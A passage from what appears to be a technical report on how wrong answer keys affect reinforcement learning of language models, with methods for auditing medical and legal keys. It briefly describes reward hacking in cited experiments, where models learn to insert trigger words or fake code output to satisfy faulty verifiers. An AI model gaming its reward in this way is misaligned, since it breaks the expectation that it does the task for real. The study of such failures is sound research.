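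Common training settings weaken the claim further. Rad and colleagues switched off the penalty for straying from a reference model. With the penalty on, their equations predict that accuracy will settle between its starting level and 100%, and closer to the starting level when J is smaller. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues that used this penalty, a fixed number of passes and no cap on updates. In those experiments, random flips lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, depending heavily on the model, and restoring the cap recovered about 6 points in a short test.

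Random errors in individual rewards can do more damage than errors that invert the rewards for a whole group of rollouts on the same question. In work by Plesner and colleagues, inverting all the rewards in up to 15% of groups kept the best validation score within 2 points of the clean run. Flipping the rewards of 10% of individual rollouts lowered the score by 3.0 to 4.7 points. This is probably because a group with equal rewards produces no update, and the rewards are still equal after all of them are inverted. If only one reward is flipped in a group of eight correct rollouts, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.65, and the model learns to avoid a correct answer.

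### Why the average J misleads for an answer key

J is defined separately for each question. It was the same for every question in the Python experiment because the flips did not depend on the problem, but with an answer key it varies between questions.

A key to two-answer questions might have 10% of its answers wrong. On the correctly keyed questions, the verifier rewards every correct rollout and no incorrect one, so J is +1. On the wrongly keyed questions it does the reverse, so J is −1. The average J is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, the same as for the verifier that errs at random on one rollout in ten.

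The equation, applied to each question separately, predicts different results for these two cases. With the random verifier, the model slowly learns the correct answer to every question, so more training improves its accuracy. With the faulty key, it learns at full speed on the 90% of questions whose keyed answers are correct, but more training moves it towards the wrong answer on the rest. Its accuracy on the training questions therefore ends at 90%.

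When a wrongly keyed question has more than two options, its J depends on which answers the model tends to give. In the example of the pregnant patient, three of the eight rollouts gave the correct drug, nitrofurantoin, and two gave ampicillin.

| Keyed answer | Correct rollouts rewarded | Incorrect rollouts rewarded | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrofurantoin (correct) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 5 | +1 |
| Ampicillin (wrong) | 0 of 3 | 2 of 5 | −0.4 |
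| A wrong option that no rollout chose | 0 of 3 | 0 of 5 | 0 |

The last row is an inactive noisy label, which the equation correctly places in the neutral regime. In the middle row, J will fall from −0.4 towards −1, because training makes ampicillin more common among the model's wrong answers and so raises the false positive rate.

How the trained model answers new questions depends on how the errors in the key are related, which the equation for a single question does not cover. If the errors are scattered over unrelated subjects, the model still learns the right general rule from the correctly keyed questions around each one, and it may memorise a few exceptions without applying them elsewhere. If the errors all follow a withdrawn guideline, every training question on that condition has a negative J, and none trains the model towards the current answer. Averaging J over the whole key hides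 this, because a two-answer key that is 1% out of date has an average J of 0.98 even if that 1% includes every question on one disease.

### Training on answers that are truly wrong

Shao and colleagues had used, as their wrong answers, answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a simple checker had marked incorrect. Zhu and Kang inspected 20 of these by hand and found that 8 were correct. Those 8 had been marked incorrect either because the original key was incomplete or because the checker had failed to recognise the same answer in another form.

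To clean the whole set, they had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem and used a program to compare the supposedly wrong answers with these lists. GPT-5 then rechecked the answers that still appeared wrong. They inspected samples of 100 by hand and revised GPT-5's instructions until a sample contained no mistakes, which puts the remaining error rate below about 3%. The process removed 16.4% of the set and left 12,769 problems with answers that were almost certainly wrong.

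They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO separately on this set and on a correct key. The model trained on the wrong key scored 9.0 percentage points lower than the one trained on the correct key on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on problems from AIME and 8.5 lower on problems from AMC, two American mathematics competitions. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box, and its chance of finding a correct answer in several attempts was up to 6.1 points below the untrained model's. Some of the competition problems are newer than the model, so memorised answers cannot explain all of these results.

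The loss grew with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%, and Zhu and Kang found no safe level. If the loss rises evenly between those two figures, removing the 16.4% of labels that were correct would have increased the loss by only about 1.5 points. Zhu and Kang reported a loss of 9 points and Shao and colleagues reported 5, so leaked correct answers probably explain only part of the difference.

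Random wrong answers did even more damage. When the keyed answer was a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, accuracy ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. Yang and colleagues' model improved with 90% inactive wrong labels, but the other 10% of its labels were correct and gave it something to learn. When every keyed answer was random, rollouts could earn a reward only by matching one by accident. A lone match in a group of 16, the size Zhu and Kang used, has an advantage of +3.87. Repeatedly reinforcing accidental matches would plausibly ruin a model, although nobody has tested this explanation.

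Zhu and Kang's second experiment used mistakes made by people, which are less artificial than wrong answers written by the model itself. The task was to turn a question in plain English into a database query. They drew 600 examples from the training set of BIRD, a widely used dataset. One researcher proposed a correction for each faulty example and another checked it, repeating this until the correction passed. They corrected 372 of the 600 examples, or 62%. They then trained five models on the original examples and on the corrected ones, and tested them on a test set that others had already corrected.

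Training on the originals gave accuracy 5.7% to 12.1% lower, depending on the model. The models had between 32 billion and 685 billion parameters, so the bad key reduced accuracy even in large models. This evidence comes closest to the case of a professional answer key, because ordinary human error produced the faults and independent checking removed them from the test. However, it covers only one, very high error rate.

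Some developers write no key and reward whatever answer the model gives most often. This is an extreme case of a key that shares the model's mistakes. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that accuracy with this method improved at first and then fell quickly, because the majority answer was wrong more often as training went on. Leaving out the questions with a wrong majority answer kept performance stable. A stored key cannot drift this way, but a developer who rebuilds the key with each new version of the model could cause the same decline.

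### Errors that follow a pattern

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) separates random errors from systematic ones. A random error is equally likely to affect any correct answer, and equally likely to affect any incorrect one. A systematic error depends on the question and on what the model writes, so the model can learn to trigger or avoid it, and the error rate changes during training.

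They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers, using new problems at each step. Both models started at about 20% correct and reached 90% with a perfect verifier. They then built specific faults into the verifier and tracked true accuracy alongside the reward. Training went one of three ways.

Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% mostly caused a delay, in which accuracy rose more slowly but reached nearly the same level. Systematic false negatives, even drastic ones, mostly did the same. When the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen learned to reply in Chinese, and its accuracy then recovered.

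In a plateau, accuracy rises but levels off too early. This happened when the verifier also accepted answers close to the correct sum. Within about 50 steps, nearly every rollout was close enough to earn the reward, so training no longer pushed the model toward exact answers.

In a collapse, accuracy falls, sometimes to almost zero. Gupta and Joshi made the verifier accept any response that contained a certain word. They report that when the word was "Certainly", the model put it in front of otherwise sound working, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. With "python", the model wrote imitation code followed by an invented result, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a perfect verifier.

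Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by whether the trigger tends to appear in better or worse answers. They measure this by averaging the advantages that a perfect verifier would have given to all rollouts containing the trigger. If the average is negative and the trigger is common from the start, the reward reinforces a harmful habit and training tends to collapse. If the average is positive, training tends to level off. A rare trigger with a negative average usually disappears before it does harm.

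The verifier's initial error rate did not predict these results. When the team halved the range of accepted near-misses, allowing only those above the correct sum or only those below it, the verifier made fewer mistakes at first. But the outcome was worse, especially for OLMo, apparently because the one-sided range trained the model to overestimate or underestimate.

This last result is relevant to medical scores. An outdated scoring formula may give values that are consistently too high or too low, and a key built on it would train the model to err in the same direction for every patient. A symmetrical tolerance, like the 5% in MedCalc-Bench, carries the milder risk that the model learns to give a good estimate instead of the exact value. Nobody has tested either effect on clinical scores.

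However, the study covers only faults that depend on the model's output, and its researchers name dependence on the question as the next thing to examine. A wrong answer key is a fault that depends on the question, so the model cannot cause it through what it writes. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi treat errors tied to particular inputs separately. They conclude that these errors gradually reduce accuracy or stay bounded, without the sudden collapse that an exploitable trigger can cause.

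An outdated guideline seems to lie between the two cases. The model can tell from the subject of a question when the old answer will earn the reward, so it can learn to apply the old rule habitually. It may already do so often when training starts, and the old rule is wrong under current guidance. Egashira and colleagues saw collapse under these conditions. Here the damage would probably stay within that subject, because the old answer earns no reward on questions about other diseases.

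### Differences between models and subjects

A share of wrong answers that does no harm to one model can ruin the training of another. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* compared Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, on questions in physics, chemistry and biology, and on puzzles about graphs (networks of points and links). The researchers replaced a share of the answers in the key with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, so training rewarded these errors from the start. Most runs used 2,048 problems, selected because the model solved each in some but not all of 16 attempts.

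With up to 30% of the answers replaced, most models scored about as well as they did with the clean key. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% replaced, but Llama models in the same subjects, and Qwen models on the graph puzzles, got worse when 50% or more were replaced.

The study attributes this to what the models had learned before RLVR began. Qwen2.5-Math's earlier training included an extra trillion tokens of mathematical text, whereas graph puzzles are rare in any model's training data. In mathematics, at least, the fragile models also tended to reach correct answers through reasoning that did not support them, which suggests they were memorising answers.

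To test this, the team trained Llama-3.2-3B on a further 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, followed by SFT on worked reasoning. With 70% of the key wrong, this model learned more than any other version of Llama in the comparison. SFT on reasoning without the extra mathematical text brought no meaningful improvement at that error rate.

A medical model might gain tolerance in the same way from prior training on medical text. But that training would also reinforce any outdated answers in the text, making the model more likely to match an outdated key. The mathematics experiments could not show this drawback, because theorems do not go out of date.

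### Which results conflict

The results on random errors do not contradict Zhu and Kang's, because in their experiments wrong answers were rewarded on every pass. Zhu and Kang make a similar point against Lv and colleagues, arguing that random flips differ from the errors of a rule-based verifier, which repeats the same mistake each time.

The disagreement with the weak-supervision study is harder to explain, since both teams trained Qwen2.5 models on the models' own wrong answers in mathematics. At low error rates, the two studies differ more in wording than in results. Zhu and Kang measured a loss of 1.5 points at 10% error, and a result that far below the clean run could also be described as "close to" it. On a test of 500 questions, sampling error alone is about 2 points when accuracy is near 75%.

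The two studies emphasize different comparisons at high error rates. A model can keep most of its gains over the untrained version and still score several points below one trained on a clean key. The studies may also differ in the share of answers that were actually wrong. If 16% of the replacement answers in the weak-supervision study were correct, as in the set that Zhu and Kang checked, its actual error rate would have been 59% rather than 70%.

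Even so, one team saw accuracy decline steadily as errors increased, while the other saw Qwen's accuracy hold up at error rates well past 50%. The weak-supervision study used far fewer problems than Zhu and Kang, kept only those its models sometimes solved, and averaged 16 answers per test question instead of taking one. Any of these choices could have contributed to the different results, and no known experiment has separated their effects.

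### What can be inferred for medicine and law

None of these experiments used a medical or legal key, with the partial exception of the dementia study in the previous section. That study's altered scores were mostly values the model would not have predicted, so J was near 0 for most of them. The other tasks were mathematics, programming, database queries, puzzles and some science. Apart from the BIRD runs, most of the models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters.

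The mathematics results suggest that clerical errors in a few per cent of the key, scattered over many subjects, would lower overall accuracy by perhaps 1 or 2 percentage points. The loss could be larger on multiple-choice questions, where guesses often match a wrong key. A clerical error in a large key is worth fixing when someone finds it, but it is unlikely to spoil a training run.

Errors in professional keys are often less scattered than that. The misspelt variable in MedCalc-Bench affected one score for every patient with liver disease, and an amended statute affects every question that depends on it. Errors in a key that a language model helped write may resemble Zhu and Kang's self-generated wrong answers more than random noise. In each case, the useful figure is the share of wrong answers among questions that depend on the same rule, formula or source.

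Suppose a legal key has 5,000 two-answer questions, and 50 of them depend on a provision that the legislature has since amended. If all 50 still have the old answer, the key is 99% correct. Training could still teach the model the old provision thoroughly, and its score on a test with the same mix of subjects would drop by at most 1 percentage point when graded against current law. If the test's answers came from the same outdated source, the score would not drop at all. Zhu and Kang avoided this problem in the database experiment by using a test in which others had corrected 161 of the 498 original answers.

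## Auditing a key for wrong answers

An audit should estimate how much of the key is wrong and list the answers to correct. Having experts check a random sample can give a sound estimate but misses most of the wrong answers. Searching for suspicious answers finds many more of them but can't be used to estimate the overall rate, so a full audit does both.

1. Draw a random sample of questions to estimate the error rate.
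2. Have experts answer the sampled questions before they see the key.
3. Screen the rest of the key automatically, usually with a language model that works out its own answers.
4. Send experts the questions on which the automatic answer and the key differ most.

The automatic screen saves experts' time, which is scarce. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) provides eight medical datasets with reward functions, so that developers can train on them directly. One of these, MedMCQA, has 182,822 training questions from Indian medical entrance examinations. At three minutes a question, a physician would need more than 9,000 hours to check them all and 15 hours to check a sample of 300.

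### The sample and its margin of error

Suppose experts check 300 randomly drawn questions and find 24 wrong keyed answers. The estimated error rate is 24/300 = 8%. Another sample of 300 would give a slightly different figure, and a 95% confidence interval shows how large the difference could plausibly be. Wilson's method, which works well for small percentages, puts the two ends of the interval at

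(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share found wrong (0.08), n is the sample size (300) and z is 1.96. The formula becomes (0.0864 ± 0.0314)/1.0128, which gives limits of 5.4% and 11.6%. At those rates, a key of 10,178 questions, the number Zhang and colleagues used to train Med-RLVR, would have roughly 550 to 1,180 wrong answers.

The width of the interval depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the size of the key. Halving the width takes about four times as many questions. If experts find 96 wrong answers in a sample of 1,200, the interval runs from 6.6% to 9.7%. If they find none in a sample of 300, the true error rate is probably below about 1%.

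A simple random sample is a poor way to find errors that share a cause. In the earlier example, 50 of a legal key's 5,000 questions depended on one amended provision. A sample of 300 would contain three of these on average, and about one sample in 20 would contain none. An auditor who found three errors would report an error rate of 1%, correct those three and leave the other 47 in place. To avoid this, the auditor should note the rule, formula or source behind every error and then check every other question that depends on it.

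Sampling from each topic separately also helps. MedCalc-Bench has 55 score calculators, so six questions from each would make 330. If a coding fault makes half of a calculator's answers wrong, the chance that six sampled questions all miss it is 0.5⁶, or under 2%. If the fault affects only a tenth of them, the chance is 0.9⁶, or 53%. The misspelt variable name that Krohn-Grimberghe found in the MedCalc-Bench code affected only patients with liver disease, so a small sample could easily have missed it. When a script computes the key, someone should therefore also check the script against the published formulas.

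### Experts answer before they see the key

Reviewers who see the keyed answer first may talk themselves into accepting it. To prevent this, reviewers answer the question themselves before seeing the key, then compare the two answers. Hiding an option letter is easy, so there is little reason to skip this step.

Experts make mistakes too, and when most of the key is correct, even a few mistakes distort the estimate of its error rate. Suppose 5% of the keyed answers are wrong, and a reviewer working alone disputes 90% of those and, by mistake, 3% of the correct ones. The reviewer disputes 4.5% + 2.85% = 7.35% of the key, and nearly four in ten of these disputes are mistaken.

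A second stage removes most of the mistaken objections. The reviewer, who first answered without seeing the key, now sees the keyed answer, looks up the rule that should decide the question, and either withdraws the objection or records a source for it. A second expert, who also answered without seeing the key, does the same. If both reject the keyed answer for the same reason, it is very probably wrong. If they disagree, the question may be contested, and the auditor should not count it as a wrong key.

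Reviewers also need more choices than "right" and "wrong". A question can lack the information needed to answer it, have several defensible readings, or have an answer that was correct when written but is now outdated. Each problem needs a different repair, and a reviewer can record the reason in a few seconds while they still remember the case.

### Reviews of medical examination questions

Med-RLVR's training set came from MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing questions. Saab, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine*, used MedQA to test Med-Gemini, a family of Google models, and had several clinicians independently relabel the questions. The clinicians judged that 7.4% of the questions were unfit for testing because they lacked key information, had an incorrect answer or allowed more than one plausible interpretation.

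By the definition used here, a key is wrong only if its answer is incorrect, so at most 7.4% of the questions have a wrong key. But the other faults can distort a reward too. If a question leaves out a decisive test result, the model earns the reward by guessing what the question's writer had in mind. The 7.4% figure is also large compared with the differences that such tests measure. Med-Gemini's best score was 91.1%, so it disagreed with the key on 8.9% of questions, and it beat Google's previous medical model by 4.6 percentage points.

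*Medical Agents Bench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (Shao, Tang and colleagues, 2025) gives a much smaller number. The researchers assembled 862 difficult questions from eight medical datasets, including MedQA, and had four medical students in their clinical years review them. The group discussed any question a student flagged and removed it if at least two agreed with the objection. They removed 5 questions for wrong answers, 5 for too little clinical context and 11 for clinical irrelevance. If the 862 excludes these 21 questions, they made up 2.4% of the candidates.

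That is surprisingly low, because the team kept a question only if fewer than half of the models they tested gave the keyed answer. Good models sometimes fail to match a key because it is wrong, so this filter should have raised the share of wrong keys. The review procedure may explain the low count. The students each read their own subset, with some overlap, so the group might never have discussed a fault that one reader missed. They were also not yet qualified doctors, and may well have been unable to answer questions that most models failed. Their measured agreement, a kappa of 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was about how many reasoning steps a question needs, not whether its answer was right.

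Developers often apply the same filter when they build a training set, discarding questions that the model already answers correctly, and this raises the share of wrong answers in the remaining key. Suppose 5% of a key is wrong, and the model gives the keyed answer to 90% of the correctly keyed questions and to 10% of the wrongly keyed ones. If the developer drops every question on which the model matched the key, 9.5% of the original set remains with a correct key and 4.5% with a wrong one. Almost a third of the remaining key is then wrong. Developers therefore have to estimate the error rate from a sample drawn after filtering, since the rate for the full key no longer applies.

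Language models used as verifiers can also mask errors in an answer key. Warner and colleagues remark that some recent models have enough medical knowledge to correct poor reference answers while grading against them, which they call both a benefit and an issue. In training, such a verifier would reward the right answer despite the key, but the wrong entry would stay in the file and cause wrong rewards if someone later switched to a simpler verifier. Developers can screen for these entries with little extra work by having the verifier flag every reference answer it grades as wrong.

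### Questions that have no correct answer

Some keyed answers cannot be replaced with a correct one because the question has no answer. Ye and colleagues print two such cases in full, which show that these questions can affect training in opposite ways.

One wrong answer concerns a 58-year-old man with diabetes, admitted to hospital with severely acidic blood. The task is to calculate his anion gap, a measure of unaccounted-for acid in the blood, corrected for the protein albumin. His note contains no albumin value, and GPT-4 mistook his haemoglobin of 17.1 g/dL for albumin, although no patient could have so much albumin. The uncorrected gap is 136 − 101 − 5 = 30. The usual correction adds 2.5 × (4 − albumin), so the script computed 30 + 2.5 × (4 − 17.1) = −2.75 and stored that as the answer.

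A model would earn a reward here only if it confused the same two proteins. In most rollouts, it would probably answer 30 or report that the albumin value is missing, and neither response would be rewarded. The keyed answer is absurd, but it is close to inactive in the sense used earlier.

The other case is the sodium question mentioned earlier, in which the key applies a correction for high blood sugar to a woman whose blood sugar was low. Her sodium was 141 and her glucose 33, so the formula gives 141 + 0.024 × (33 − 100) = 139.392, which looks like an ordinary sodium value. With the 5% tolerance, the verifier accepts anything from 132.4 to 146.4, which covers the whole normal range printed in her note. A model that applies the formula without thinking earns the reward, as does one that copies 141, but a model that points out the mistake in the question gets nothing. This label is active,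 and it trains the model to apply the formula even when it should object to the question.

An auditor who ranks errors by size would put the −2.75 first and might never reach the 139.392, which does more harm in training. It is therefore worth having the automatic screen check whether a question can be answered at all, separately from checking the answer.

Making abstention the keyed answer, the remedy described earlier, only works if the model can abstain. The instructions in Ye and colleagues' training runs allowed the model to answer "unknown", but only sparingly, since a model that declines too readily is no use to a clinic. Multiple-choice questions usually offer no such option. MetaMedQA, one of the test sets in Medmarks, adds options for expressing uncertainty and includes questions that can't be answered. Models do not necessarily get better at handling such questions as they improve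 elsewhere. When Warner and colleagues had OpenAI's gpt-oss models reason for longer, scores rose on nearly every test, but not on one that requires the model to recognise that none of the options is correct.

Other questions omit information needed to determine the answer. Many MedCalc-Bench notes follow a patient over weeks or months, and the question doesn't specify whether to compute the score at admission, at the worst point or at discharge. Other scores, such as one that converts methadone doses, depend on which guideline applies.

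### The MedCalc-Bench audit

Ye and colleagues' audit of MedCalc-Bench is the fullest published example of steps 3 and 4. GPT-3.5 had matched the patient notes to calculators before GPT-4 extracted any values for the original key, and some of the resulting questions did not suit the patient at all. The audit covered the 1,047 test questions and about half of the 10,053 training questions, in three phases.

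| Phase | Who checked | Saw the original answer? | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Audit | Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | Yes, with the extracted values and the formula | All 1,047 test questions | 279 flagged (26.6%) |
| 2. Recomputation | Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search and a Python interpreter | No | All 1,047 test questions and 5,183 training questions | 286 test answers likely wrong (27.3%) |
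| 3. Adjudication | Three physicians | No, in most cases | 50 test questions with large disagreements | Physicians agreed with 10 original and 37 recomputed answers |

In the first phase, Gemini examined each test question five times, and the team flagged a keyed answer only if at least four of the five runs found a clinically meaningful error. The flagged answers involved 40 of the 55 calculators. The causes were misread values, faulty scoring rules and unanswerable questions. A physician picked seven flagged cases from his own specialty and agreed with the criticism in all seven. This is weak evidence that the flags were correct, because he reviewed so few cases and chose them himself, and it doesn't show how many errors Gemini missed.

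In the second phase, Gemini started over with only the note and the question. It looked up the scoring rule and computed the score, again five times. The team accepted an answer if four runs agreed, or if three agreed and another came close. This produced new answers for 887 of the 1,047 test questions. Of these, 220 differed from the original by more than 5% and another 66 were abstentions, for a total of 286.

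The 27.3% is 286 of all 1,047 questions, so it treats the original answers as right for the 160 questions on which Gemini could not settle. Among the 887 questions with a new answer, that answer differs from the original in 32.2%. Ye and colleagues reasonably suspect that the unsettled questions have a higher error rate than the others.

The paper cites the similar results of the first two phases, 26.6% and 27.3%, as reassurance. But the same model carried out both phases, and if it misunderstands a scoring rule, it will probably do so whether or not it sees the original answer. The two phases may also have flagged different questions despite the similar totals. An auditor who wants independent evidence should use a model from another developer in one phase and report how many questions both models flagged.

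For the third phase, the team ranked the test questions by how far the original and recomputed answers differed, counting every abstention as the largest possible difference. They drew 50 questions from this list and assigned each to one physician, who worked out the answer. The physicians agreed with the recomputed answer in 37 cases (74%, 95% interval 60% to 84%) and with the original in 10 (20%, 95% interval 11% to 33%). For whole-number scores below 20, the team counted answers one point apart as agreeing, which is more lenient than the exact match MedCalc-Bench requires.

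These figures show which key to trust when the two disagree. They are not error rates for the whole test set, because the team chose questions on which the keys disagreed. If the physicians would have rejected 80% of all 286 disputed answers, about 229 original answers would be wrong, or 22% of the test set. The number could be lower, because smaller disagreements may be less clear-cut, or higher, because no physician checked the answers that Gemini had not changed. The physician rejected the recomputed answer in 13 cases, so a developer who had replaced the old key with Gemini's would have introduced wrong answers for about a quarter of the reviewed questions.

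Ye and colleagues also project an error of 19.8% for the original test key and at most 9.2% for the recomputed one. These figures are average percentage deviations from the physicians' scores, not shares of wrong answers, and were calculated by assuming that every unflagged original answer was perfect.

A random sample would have filled the main gap in this design. Suppose experts had checked 300 random questions and found 24 wrong answers, 18 of which the automatic screen had also flagged. The screen would catch an estimated 75% of errors, with a 95% confidence interval of 55% to 88%, and the developer could estimate how many errors remained after the clean-up. Nobody can make this estimate for MedCalc-Bench without physicians' answers to the unflagged questions.

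Another audit of the same test set reached a much lower figure. Ye and colleagues report that Wang, Xia and colleagues recommended removing 10.3% of the questions after a clinician review and accepted the original answers to the rest. That audit looked for questions to discard, while the other recomputed every answer. This difference is a good reason to state how an error rate was obtained when quoting it.

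MedCalc-Bench has since gone through several revisions. Ye and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, and it scored 62.6% on the original version and 80.5% on version 1.2 of November 2025. The newer version has 1,100 questions instead of 1,047, so the corrected key isn't the only difference. Even so, a score on this test means little without the version number, and the same is true of results from training on it. Warner and colleagues used a later release called MedCalc-Bench Verified as one of three sources of reward in a trial run, but Ye and colleagues had found it unclear in what sense that release was verified.

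### Training on the original and the recomputed key

Ye and colleagues then tested whether the errors affected reinforcement learning. They used GRPO to train two copies of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on the same 4,593 questions in the same order, sampling eight rollouts per question. They rewarded one copy for matching the original key and the other for matching the recomputed key. On 887 test questions, the copy trained with the original key scored 62.6% and the other scored 71.4%. The recomputed key gave the higher score in all nine combinations of learning rate and penalty that they tried.

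Unlike the dementia study, this experiment used naturally occurring errors, and they were in the answers to the same task on which the team tested the model. Chance in the choice of test questions would explain a difference of about 4 points at most, so changing the training key did change what the model learned. It is harder to say how much of that change made the model better at medicine.

The main difficulty is that the team graded both copies against answers recomputed with the same Gemini procedure that produced the second copy's training key. If Gemini always uses one version of a formula, or always computes a score at admission when the note doesn't specify a time, the second copy will learn to do the same and get credit for it on the test. The first copy loses marks wherever it learned a different convention, even a defensible one. Part of the gap may therefore measure how well each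 copy learned to match Gemini's answers.

Abstentions may account for much of the gap between the two copies. The keyed answer was "unknown" for 66 of the 887 test questions and for 5.7% of the recomputed training key. Answering "unknown" never earns a reward under the original key, so training on it teaches the model not to abstain. At the extreme, the copy trained on the original key would have got all 66 wrong and the copy trained on the recomputed key all 66 right, which alone would produce a gap of 7.4 points. The two copies would then have scored 67.6% and 69.1% on the other 821 questions. The real split is probably less extreme. Learning to abstain is a real improvement, but a developer could achieve it by relabelling a few hundred unanswerable questions, without recomputing thousands of scores.

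The team also left out every question on which Gemini's runs disagreed, 160 from the test set and 590 from the training set. These are likely the hardest questions and the ones with the least reliable answers under either key. Including them would probably lower both accuracies and could widen or narrow the gap.

Ye and colleagues note that accuracy fell by much less than the share of wrong answers, and they suggest that reinforcement learning has some resilience to a faulty key. The accuracy figures aren't enough to establish this. A model that reproduced the original key perfectly, errors included, would still match the recomputed key on 601 of the 887 test questions, or 67.8%. The first copy scored lower, at 62.6%, so it could have learned most of the errors or few of them. A direct test would count how often the first copy gives the old value on the 220 questions where the two keys give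 different values.

Their version of GRPO may also have limited the damage, because it does not divide by the standard deviation. As the earlier formulas show, omitting this division weakens the push towards a wrong keyed answer.

The researchers more cautiously interpret the gap of almost 9 points as a measure of how much a conclusion can depend on the choice of key, which is a safe reading. To find out whether the recomputed key made a better medical model, the team would need physicians to answer a random sample of test questions, including those that Gemini could not settle, without seeing either key. It could then grade both copies of the model against the physicians' answers and report the results for answerable and unanswerable questions separately. If one copy is right and the other wrong on about a quarter of the questions, a sample of 300 would be enough to confirm a gap of 9 points,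 but not one of 2.

### Auditing a legal key

The error rates above can't be used to estimate errors in legal keys, because they reflect how particular medical datasets were made. Examination boards write and review their questions, which may be why MedQA has far fewer faults than a key that language models helped to produce. A team with a legal key needs its own sample, but the sampling arithmetic is the same. The reviewers' checks should depend on where the keyed answers came from.

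For keys based on court judgments, such as the prison terms and fines used to train LegalOne, much of the audit is clerical. A reviewer compares the stored value with the text of the judgment and doesn't have to decide whether the judge was right. Kim and colleagues did a similar check on their dementia data and found 11 errors in 600 extracted scores. If those 600 were a random sample, the error rate was between 1.0% and 3.3%. Software can do most of this checking because both the stored value and its source are in writing.

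Auditing a key to law examination questions takes lawyers, but the auditor should first compare the answer letters stored in the key with the official answers, which catches copying errors with little effort. Lawyers then answer a sample of the questions without seeing the key. They have to know the date and jurisdiction of the examination, or they will apply current law and report answers as wrong that were correct when the examination was set.

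A dataset of contract questions may show the model a single clause when the definition that decides its meaning is elsewhere in the document. Reviewers should answer each question twice, first from the excerpt the model sees and then from the whole contract. If the answers differ, the key may be right for the whole contract but reward the model for guessing.

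## Answers that hold only at a certain date or in a certain place

An answer key can match its sources exactly, and pass an audit on that basis, yet still reward wrong answers because a source has since changed or applies only in another country. A superseded answer was once correct, so textbooks, lecture notes and court opinions repeated it for years, and the model learned from them. Few people have ever defended the answer that a misprinted option letter points to. A misprint also affects only one question, while a single revision to a source can put a whole group of keyed answers out of date on the same day.

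### How often models give the superseded answer

The effect of an outdated key under RLVR depends on p, the probability that the model gives the old answer. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide a rough estimate of p in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*. They collected successive versions of clinical guidelines from the same organisation on the same topic and used language models to find recommendations that had changed. Each of the 721 changes became a multiple-choice question that named the year of the newer guideline. The options were the current recommendation, the old one, two plausible distractors and "I don't know". Fourteen models answered each question with the options in three different orders. The table gives the percentages for five of these models, whose remaining answers were invalid or "I don't know".

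| Model | Current recommendation | Old recommendation | Two distractors together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7 | 15.1 | 2.9 |
| MedGemma-27B | 53.7 | 15.6 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 46.3 | 17.9 | 10.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.6 | 23.8 | 16.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.6 | 27.1 | 15.6 |

All 14 models chose the old recommendation more often than both distractors combined. GPT-5 chose it about ten times as often as the average distractor, and Qwen2.5-7B about three times. Stronger models made both kinds of mistake less often, but the decline was smaller for outdated answers. From Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-5, the share of distractors fell by more than 80%, while the share of old recommendations fell by less than half.

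If p were 0.15 for every question, at least one rollout in a group of eight would match an outdated key 73% of the time. The average would also be 0.15 if the model always gave the old answer to 15% of the questions and never to the others. GRPO would then have no effect on any question, because all its rollouts would earn the same reward. Real models probably fall between these extremes.

Another test suggests that p can be much higher. MedGUIDE is a 2025 set of questions on cancer treatment under the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of US cancer centres. For *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) had experts compare part of it with the latest guidelines. The answer key was still correct for only 43.8% of the questions on the most common type of lung cancer, yet Gemini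 3.1 Pro matched it on 85.1% of them. Even if Gemini matched every answer that was still valid, it gave the outdated answer to 73% of the other questions. The options may not include the current recommendation, so Gemini might not suggest the old treatment if it were asked without them. This hardly matters to a developer who trains on such questions, because the rollouts match the outdated key either way.

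A single guideline update can also make several answers outdated at once. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, started from Guan and colleagues' collection of guidelines and extracted 1,709 changed recommendations from 308 updates, an average of 5.5 per update. The largest category was new recommendations, with 541. Only 73 changes replaced one recommendation with another, and 75 removed one. Most of the rest altered a dose, a threshold, a procedure or the patients covered. Searching an answer key for the names of withdrawn treatments will therefore miss most of the changes.

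An outdated answer in the key is likely to be an active label, and the errors from one revision are systematic. This is an inference from the formulas for GRPO and experiments with faulty verifiers in arithmetic. The MedCalc-Bench training runs cannot confirm it, because the original key contained every kind of fault at once.

### Methadone under two conversion rules

Doctors compare opioid doses by converting them to morphine milligram equivalents, the amount of morphine with roughly the same strength. For a patient who takes 80 mg of methadone a day, the result depends on which guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) applies. Under the 2016 guideline, the conversion factor for methadone increases at higher doses, according to an archived CDC page, and Ye and colleagues give it as 12 for anything above 60 mg a day. *CDC Clinical Practice Guideline for Prescribing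 Opioids for Pain* (Dowell, Ragan and colleagues, 2022) updated the 2016 guideline, and the CDC's implementation guide for it lists a single factor of 4.7.

- Older rule: 80 × 12 = 960. With a 5% tolerance, the verifier accepts anything from 912 to 1,008.
- Current rule: 80 × 4.7 = 376. The verifier accepts anything from 357.2 to 394.8.

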